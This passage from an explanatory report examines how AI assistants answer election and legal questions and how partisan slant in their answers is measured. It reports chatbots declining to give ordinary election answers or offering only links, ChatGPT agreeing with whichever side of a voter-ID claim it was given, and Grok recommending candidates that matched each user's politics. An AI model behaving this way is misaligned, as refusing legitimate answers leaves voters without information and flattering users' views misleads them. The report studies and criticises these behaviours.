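| Answer with a referral | The user can act on the answer and check it | The user may ignore the referral | The rule depends on the state or county, or has changed recently |
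| Links only | The assistant makes no legal claims of its own | The user has to find and interpret the answer | The assistant can't confirm the current rule |
| Decline | The assistant can't give a wrong answer | Correct answers disappear too | Rarely, and then with a link to a reliable source |

AI assistants commonly declined to answer election questions in 2024. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* describes Google limiting Gemini's election answers in India, the United States, Britain and the European Union. *Voter’s Helper*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's new search product declined election questions around that year's US election and referred users elsewhere.

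There was good reason for this caution. The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch found that Gemini was extremely effective at blocking questions about three German state elections when people used it in a browser. Through the developer interface, which did not block them in the same way, 45% to 60% of its answers were inaccurate, so blocking probably prevented many errors. Blocking is harder to justify now, because Gemini 3.5 Flash gave accurate and complete answers to 84% of the English questions in the Institute's 2026 test. Blocking those questions would mostly have withheld good answers. The two tests covered different countries and questions, but the improvement is large.

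*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer more questions about the midterms. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also count refusals against a model in their tests for political bias. Spanish speakers have gained less from this change, since in Gardner's figures they were more than twice as likely as English speakers to get a refusal, an error message or no answer.

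In February 2026, partway through States United's second round, Google began answering election questions with links instead of summaries. Earlier summaries had averaged 224.5 words and 3.7 links. The new responses had a nine-word line, "Here are top web results for exploring this topic", and an average of 9.6 links, so someone who asked for the date of a primary got about ten pages to look through. Summaries came back on several days that month, and spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects still got them.

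States United reports that Google's referrals to state election sites fell from 55.6% of responses to zero. The lists still contained an average of 1.6 state government links for anonymous users, and 1.9 for an account with a history of visiting sites that question election results, but Google no longer advised users which link to open first. Putting the state's election site at the top with a short label would have solved most of the problem without making any claim about the law.

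Google's reasons for the change are unclear. When States United asked Google's AI why its output had changed, the response listed accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetize. Language models can't reliably explain why their developers changed a product, so this response is weak evidence of commercial motives, though States United treats it as an acknowledgment of them. A statement from the company would be much better evidence.

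In June, Bernard found that Google's default search still left out AI text on election queries, while Gemini and Google's AI Mode answered them. A voter could therefore get a full answer or a list of links, depending on which Google product they used.

### Banners and built-in data

Anthropic and OpenAI both work with the nonprofit Democracy Works. When someone on Claude.ai asks about registration, polling locations, election dates or ballot information, Anthropic displays a banner linking to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service for voters. OpenAI includes the nonprofit's data in ChatGPT's answers, along with links to official sources.

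A banner is separate from the generated text, so it appears even if the model doesn't mention an official source, but it also cannot correct the text. If Claude gives a Michigan voter a registration deadline that is too late, the banner may link to the right date, but the voter has no particular reason to click. Grok's election notice has the same limitation. Built-in data can prevent the error if the model uses it and the data covers the question.

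Timing also matters. On 20 October, two weeks before Election Day, OpenAI announced that its integration was live. Registration had already closed in states such as Texas and Ohio, so if the integration started only that month, it came too late for many questions about registering there. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend keeping such partnerships running all year, because primaries and local elections also have deadlines. Perplexity's experience supports this recommendation. It opened an election hub with data from Democracy Works and the Associated Press in November 2024, but Bernard found it inactive in June 2026, during the primaries.

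OpenAI also shows live vote counts from the Associated Press, a news agency, for elections in the United States and Brazil after polls close. These counts are a good source on election night, when official results are scattered across thousands of local offices, but they do not determine who has legally won. OpenAI notes that election officials remain the authority on certified results, so once a state certifies its count, an assistant should cite the state.

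### Where a referral helps

In States United's second round, ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 39.4% of its answers. The rate was 88.2% when the researchers asked for the closest polling location and 33.6% for everything else. Google's written summaries mentioned one in 100% of polling-location answers and 50% of the others. The polling-location percentages appear to come from only 17 ChatGPT answers and nine Google summaries. Still, the gap is wide, and it makes sense because the assistant did not have the voter's address and could not match it to a precinct map, while the state's lookup tool can take an address and find the precinct.

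The same reasoning applies whenever an office holds a record about the user or has to act on their case. Suppose an Arizona voter asked on 5 November 2026 how long they had to fix a signature that did not match:

> You have until Sunday 8 November, five calendar days after Election Day. The limit is usually five business days, but a temporary state law, HB 2785, changed it for this election. It's best to contact your county recorder today, because that office has to confirm your signature before it can count your ballot.

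The referral here gives a specific office and a reason to contact it. "Check with your local election office" would be much less useful, especially if the answer gave it instead of the deadline. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy nonprofit, wants chatbots to connect people directly to pages such as "the website where you can actually register to vote".

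A link may not help a voter who can't read the page. Gardner reports that only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish. Assistants should link to the Spanish version where a state has one, and otherwise explain in Spanish what to look for on the English page.

For constitutional questions, the assistant should link to the constitutional text and to work by people who have studied it. An election office usually can't help with these. A county clerk, for example, has no special knowledge of whether "ineligible" in the Twelfth Amendment covers a twice-elected president, and no authority to decide it. Such questions fall outside the topics that trigger Anthropic's banner and the voting information that OpenAI describes. Sending the user to an election office would also suggest that the answer depends on where they live.

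| Question | Where to send the user |
|---|---|
| Where do I vote? | The state's polling-place lookup |
| Has my mail ballot arrived? | The state or county ballot tracker |
| Who is on my ballot? | The official sample ballot or candidate list |
| Can Trump serve a third term? | The Twelfth and Twenty-Second Amendments, plus a scholar on each side of the vice-presidential question |
| Who takes over if the president-elect dies? | The Twentieth Amendment and the Congressional Research Service's report |
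| Who is next in line after the vice president? | The Presidential Succession Act for the office, and the House's website for the Speaker's name |

Some questions involve both constitutional law and election administration. If someone asks in 2028 whether Trump is on the ballot in Ohio, Ohio's secretary of state can confirm that, but the answer won't show whether he could lawfully serve. The assistant should therefore cite the secretary of state for the ballot and the Constitution for eligibility.

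## How can partisan slant be detected and avoided?

An assistant shows partisan slant if the confidence, caveats or sources in its legal answers, or its willingness to help, depend on whom the answer favours. For example, it might state flatly that Barack Obama cannot be elected president again, but write that "most experts believe" the same about Donald Trump. Both replies reach the right conclusion and would pass an accuracy test, but a reader could think that Trump has a chance that Obama lacks.

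An answer can displease one party without being slanted. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on late-arriving mail ballots was a defeat for the Republican National Committee, and any accurate report of it will disappoint some Republicans. The test is whether the assistant would have reported a Republican victory in the same way. One answer can't show that, so testers compare answers to pairs of questions that differ only in the party or person involved.

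| What changes | Example | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The person the question is about | "Can Trump be elected again?" and "Can Obama be elected again?" | The conclusion, its confidence and its sources |
| The person asking | "I'm a Republican in Ohio. When must my ballot arrive?" and the same question from a Democrat | The whole answer |
| The position the user wants to defend | "Argue that voter ID laws protect elections" and "Argue that voter ID laws keep eligible people from voting" | The effort and quality of the help |

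A pair of prompts is fair only if they have no legally relevant differences. Trump and Joe Biden would be a bad pair for term limits, because Biden has won only one presidential election and could lawfully win another. Biden is still a useful control, because an assistant that says he can't be elected again either is repeating a familiar answer without applying the rule.

### What the companies measure

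Anthropic tests its models for political slant by comparing their replies to paired requests from opposing sides. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, including requests for a persuasive essay, a funny story or the research behind a position. Another model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the 2025 test) grades whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also records refusals and whether the replies acknowledge opposing views.

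In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 2025 test, on models that have since been replaced, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Gaps of a point or two mean little because grading varies. GPT-5 disagreed with Claude's grades on 8% of a sample of the same replies, and human graders in a similar exercise disagreed on 15%. The comparison between companies was also uneven, because Claude had its usual written instructions on political neutrality while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

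Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of replies even though one of them was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for example by only remarking that the issue is complex. Claude, also as a grader, failed such pairs. Claude's stricter standard suits legal questions better, because an assistant that explains the law to one user and only tells another that the subject is complicated has treated them unequally, even if both replies are polite.

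Anthropic acknowledges that the test covers mainly American politics and single replies rather than long conversations. Two other gaps matter more for legal questions. The test has no answer key, so a model could get full marks while giving both sides the same wrong answer, such as that a third election is lawful. The published score also does not show whether the uneven pairs favour one party or divide equally between them.

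OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. GPT-5 grades each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking whether it dismisses the user's view, amplifies the user's anger, presents political opinions as the model's own, covers only one side or refuses without good reason. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Most of the bias appeared in replies to angry prompts, and angry liberal prompts increased it more than angry conservative ones.

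OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because that total includes responses about recipes and computer code, the rate among political responses could be much higher. If, hypothetically, one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

The test leaves out web search, which is a serious gap for election questions. A model can be neutral when it answers from memory and still give a slanted answer because of the pages it finds. In its 2026 election policy, OpenAI cites the test as evidence of its work on neutrality, and also says ChatGPT searches the web to give better answers about elections.

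### What outsiders found

Forum AI tested four chatbots on news questions, and its *Introducing NewsBench* reports that almost a quarter of all answers failed a neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. Among the failures on election questions that had a direction, all of Claude's, 92% of ChatGPT's and 90% of Gemini's leaned left, while 76% of Grok's leaned right.

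According to The Star, Anthropic replied that it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to treat opposing viewpoints equally. The other three companies did not comment. Anthropic's request for the data is reasonable, but its reply doesn't address the finding.

Claude's 95% even-handedness score and Forum AI's 13 to 1 ratio could both be right. If only a few replies in a hundred are uneven, the score will be high, but nearly all of those few could still lean the same way. The ratio shows only the direction of the failures, not how many there were, since 13 to 1 could mean 13 answers against one or 1,300 against 100. The tests also used different questions. Anthropic asked for help with opposing arguments, while Forum AI asked about the news at a time when Republicans held the presidency. A chatbot that was too harsh on whoever governs would have looked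 left-leaning in Forum AI's test.

Matched pairs of statements can distinguish between those explanations. Forum AI gave the chatbots one such pair, "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". Grok took the conservative position both times. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received. Claude and Gemini engaged with both without taking a side. ChatGPT's failure wouldn't show up as a lean towards either party, because its two replies cancel out, but each user hears their own view confirmed.

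Another outside test produced a different result for Grok. Business Today (2026) reports that 40% of Grok's responses gave only left-leaning arguments and 33% gave only right-leaning ones. Anthropic's model gave both sides in 57% of responses and only left-leaning arguments in the other 43%. This test counted which arguments appeared rather than judging whether answers failed a neutrality check, so a chatbot's political reputation can depend on the method.

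The largest study, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025), was led by researchers at MIT. It put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November during the 2024 campaign and collected about 16 million responses. Adding demographic descriptions to the prompts changed the models' answers about the election. This matters for legal questions because an answer about a ballot deadline, for example, should depend on the voter's state but not on the voter's party or race.

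A new MIT project is studying the same problem using 2026 races. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias. Adam Berinsky, one of the project's leaders, still advised voters to be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

### A same-law test

Partisan slant is easier to detect in answers to legal questions than in answers to most political ones, because testers can find pairs of questions with the same correct answer. For example, Trump and Obama have each won two presidential elections, so an assistant should give the same answer when asked whether either can serve another term, apart from any remark about non-consecutive terms.

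A tester could write 200 questions about term limits, succession and ballot access and prepare two versions of each, changing only the politician's name. Each version should go into a new conversation on the same day, with the same settings, so that one reply can't influence the other and no court ruling comes between them. Before grading, the tester should replace the names with a phrase such as "the former president" so that graders don't know whom a reply favours. The graders then compare the two replies' conclusions, confidence, caveats, sources and offers of help, and record any difference that would change what a reader believes or does.

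Suppose that 18 of the 200 pairs differ. The assistant is consistent in 182 pairs, or 91%, which sounds good. But suppose also that 14 of the 18 differences favour Trump and four favour Obama. If the differences were only random variation, each would be equally likely to favour either man, like a coin toss. A sign test calculates how often 18 coin tosses would come out at least this unevenly in either direction:

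p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) ÷ 2¹⁸ = 2 × 4,048 ÷ 262,144 ≈ 0.03

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero through four heads. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about 3% of the time, so the result is decent evidence of slant. If the differences had split nine to nine, consistency would still have been 91%, with no sign of slant. An audit should therefore report both the number of differences and their direction.

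The result is also fragile. If one of the 14 had gone the other way, the split would have been 13 to five and p about 0.10, which most researchers would not treat as evidence of slant. Testing several assistants makes a false alarm more likely. With six unbiased assistants and the usual cut-off of 0.05, the chance that at least one looks slanted is up to 26%.

The sign test also assumes the pairs are independent. Ten rewordings of one question are not independent, because an assistant that mishandles one will probably mishandle the others. If the 14 differences came from only three underlying questions, the evidence would be much weaker than p = 0.03 suggests. The simplest remedy is to write more questions and fewer rewordings.

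It helps to ask some questions twice with the same name. If two identical Trump prompts also produce different answers about 9% of the time, most of the 18 differences probably come from the model's ordinary variability. That would not explain why the differences favour Trump, but developers would know they also have a consistency problem.

Graders also need an answer key, because an assistant can pass the matched-pair test while being wrong about both men, for example by telling users that both could win a third election. An assistant that hedged needlessly about both would also pass, so the pairs should include the settled and unsettled claims used to test hedging.

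### What *Trump v. Anderson* decided

Some cases have no natural counterpart in the other party. No Democratic presidential candidate has faced a serious attempt to remove them from the ballot under the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars people from office if they swore to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. In such cases, the best protection against slant is to state exactly what the court decided and what it left open.

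In December 2023 Colorado's supreme court ruled, four to three, that Trump had engaged in insurrection and could not appear on the state's presidential primary ballot. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 2024. All nine justices agreed that a single state could not remove a presidential candidate on this ground. Five also held that only Congress, through legislation, can enforce the Constitution's insurrection ban against federal candidates and officeholders. The other four thought the Court should not have decided who can enforce it. The Court did not rule on whether Trump had engaged in insurrection.

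"The Supreme Court cleared Trump of insurrection" is false and favours him. "The Supreme Court let an insurrectionist run" favours his opponents, because it suggests that the Court accepted Colorado's finding. "Lawyers disagree about whether Colorado could remove him" takes neither side but is false balance, since the Court settled that question. An accurate answer would be:

> No. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Colorado could not remove Trump from the presidential ballot under the Fourteenth Amendment's insurrection clause, because individual states can't enforce that clause against presidential candidates. Five of the justices added that enforcement requires a law passed by Congress. The Court did not decide whether Trump had engaged in insurrection, though Colorado's supreme court had found that he had.

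The answer needs both of its last two sentences. Without the first, Colorado's finding would seem to have survived the appeal. Readers need the second to know that a court had examined the question. A tester can check for slant by asking whether a state could use the same clause to remove a hypothetical Democratic presidential candidate. The reply should cite the same ruling and be just as firm.

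### Does neutrality conflict with accuracy?

Anthropic says an assistant fails to respect users' independence if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with the other. The objection is that legal claims are not equally strong. If one user asks for an essay arguing that a twice-elected president can win a third election, and another asks for the opposite, the assistant can quote the Twenty-Second Amendment in the second essay but has almost nothing to quote in the first. A grader looking for equally strong evidence would mark the pair as uneven, and the assistant could improve its score only by inventing evidence for one side or withholding it from the other.

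Anthropic's guidelines partly avoid this problem by asking Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, so a settled legal question should get one answer. But a scoring method that averages over pairs can still push a model towards false balance if the pairs include settled questions. Its separate measure of how often replies acknowledge opposing views has the same weakness, because acknowledging an opposing view is misleading when the question is settled.

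Applying the same rules to both users is a better standard than producing equal results. The assistant should help both write their essays, as a lawyer might draft a weak argument for a client, and tell both that the Constitution's text forbids electing anyone president a third time. Scholars do disagree on the vice-presidential question, so both essays on it should be substantial.

Someone still has to decide which claims are weak. Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI, told Bloomberg that AI companies that test themselves are "grading their own homework". But Forum AI also uses its own AI judges, which agreed with the consensus of its bipartisan experts 86% of the time. That is fairly good agreement, but the experts could share blind spots.

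Users could judge slant instead. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, who found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. Users' perceptions are a good measure of tone and of which arguments people feel an answer has ignored, but a poor way to settle what the law is, because an answer about term limits can be correct even if most readers dislike it.

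President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The truthfulness principle requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which is sound advice for unsettled law. The neutrality principle forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness test as the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

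The order covers what agencies buy, not what companies offer the public. Its weakness as a standard for election law is that the government enforcing it is often a party to the dispute. Courts have rejected some of the administration's positions on mail ballots and proof of citizenship. A company that wants federal contracts might soften an accurate account of those defeats without being asked. Publishing the questions, answer keys and graders' reasons would reduce that risk, because critics from either party could check them.

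Courts have already ruled on many legal questions, and for those the grader can compare an answer with the ruling without considering politics. Where no court has ruled, the panel of specialists used to score hedging can decide which claims are weak, provided it includes lawyers from both parties.

### Asking whom to vote for

No legal text determines whom a person should vote for, so recommending a candidate is almost inevitably slanted unless the user supplies the criteria. In July 2026 the marketing company Evertune found that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products all declined to name a candidate when asked "who should I vote for". Evertune did not test Grok or Claude.

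A chatbot's first refusal doesn't show what it will do when the user persists. In a test published in November 2026, an NPR reporter pressed chatbots to recommend candidates. OpenAI objected that this was unrepresentative, which is a fair point about how often chatbots make recommendations, but a safeguard also has to work for users who push.

An assistant can also favour a candidate without recommending anyone. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal. He would prefer tools that draw on a curated, verified database of candidates' positions. He was reluctant to dismiss AI help altogether, since most voters won't spend hours researching their options at a county office.

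Brazil, unlike the United States, has a national rule against AI systems recommending candidates or parties. Its top electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, adopted the rule in March 2026, seven months before the general election. The court's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) forbids AI providers from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties, even if the user asks. It also bans automated replies that express opinions, give voting advice, or directly or indirectly favour or disfavour a candidate.

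Compliance was poor at first. Citizen Digital's *Chatbots at the ballot box* reports that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini still ranked candidates when the news agency AFP tested them weeks later. ChatGPT called two politicians the "'technically' best options". *Boca de IA* (2026), by the Rio de Janeiro technology institute ITS Rio, compared seven assistants before and after the rule. The table shows the share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates.

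| Assistant | March 2026, before the rule | May 2026, after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |
| Average without Meta AI | 77% | 74% |

Meta AI accounts for the whole rise in ranking after the ban that ITS Rio emphasises. It blocked election questions in March, but Meta then replaced the underlying model, and by May it answered them all. Ranking fell slightly among the other six assistants. The rates for individual assistants are also imprecise, since the May figures appear to rest on only 11 answers each, so one answer moves a rate by nine points. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reports that ranking reached 90% in the institute's fourth round in August, but the questions were different because that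 round covered governors' races in every state.

The definition matters as much here as it did in the accuracy audits. Because courts had not yet interpreted the rule, ITS Rio counted any ranking, whatever it was based on. In one answer it reproduces, Claude declined to name a best candidate and then described the candidates in the order of recent polls. A voter might reasonably want that information. A unit of the electoral court was more favorable, telling prosecutors on 2 September that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when users asked for recommendations, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). The newsletter disagreed, citing a new study of eight chatbots.

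The order in which an assistant names candidates can look like favouritism. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reports on a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, of AI answers that mentioned both President Lula and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro. Lula came first in 98.7% of them. Caparroz cautions that this does not indicate political preference. Lula was the incumbent and led many polls, and either fact would explain the order. To help separate incumbency from partisan slant, a tester could look at state races where the incumbent is from Bolsonaro's side. An assistant can avoid the problem by listing candidates alphabetically and telling the user so.

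A strict ban on disfavouring candidates could also conflict with accurate reporting of eligibility law. The electoral court has barred Flávio's father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, from running. Reporting this hurts him politically, but an assistant that left it out would mislead voters about who can hold office. The ban makes sense only if it exempts accurate statements of law.

Ekō, an international campaign group, tested whether AI assistants' answers depend on the user's politics. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that between 24 June and 1 July, researchers posed as a right-wing, a progressive and a neutral voter and asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI the same 25 questions. Some answers changed with the voter's profile. Meta AI was partly or wholly wrong in 24% of its answers, ChatGPT and Grok in 12%, and Gemini in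 8%. These rates are all multiples of 4%, so they probably count questions out of 25, and the gap between Gemini and Grok may be a single question.

*Alucinação eleitoral* (Diário da Região, 2026) reports that Grok advised the conservative voter to choose Flávio Bolsonaro and the progressive one to choose Lula. This advice gave neither party an advantage, so a test that only counted which side the answers favoured would not detect a problem, but Brazil's rule still forbids such recommendations. Meta AI made its worst mistake on a legal matter, denying that Jair Bolsonaro had been convicted and jailed over the attempted coup. That error favours one side whether or not the model has any political lean, and the correct answer would have been the same for all three voters.

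Testers can check how well an assistant matches voters to parties. Before Hungary's April 2026 election, the civil liberties group Liberties gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs that corresponded to known party positions and asked for voting advice or match percentages. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) concludes that neither system gave reliable guidance, partly because both had trouble matching certain preferences to the right party. Where the law allows such help, an assistant would do better to set out each candidate's position on the issues the voter names, with a source for each, and leave the matching to the voter.
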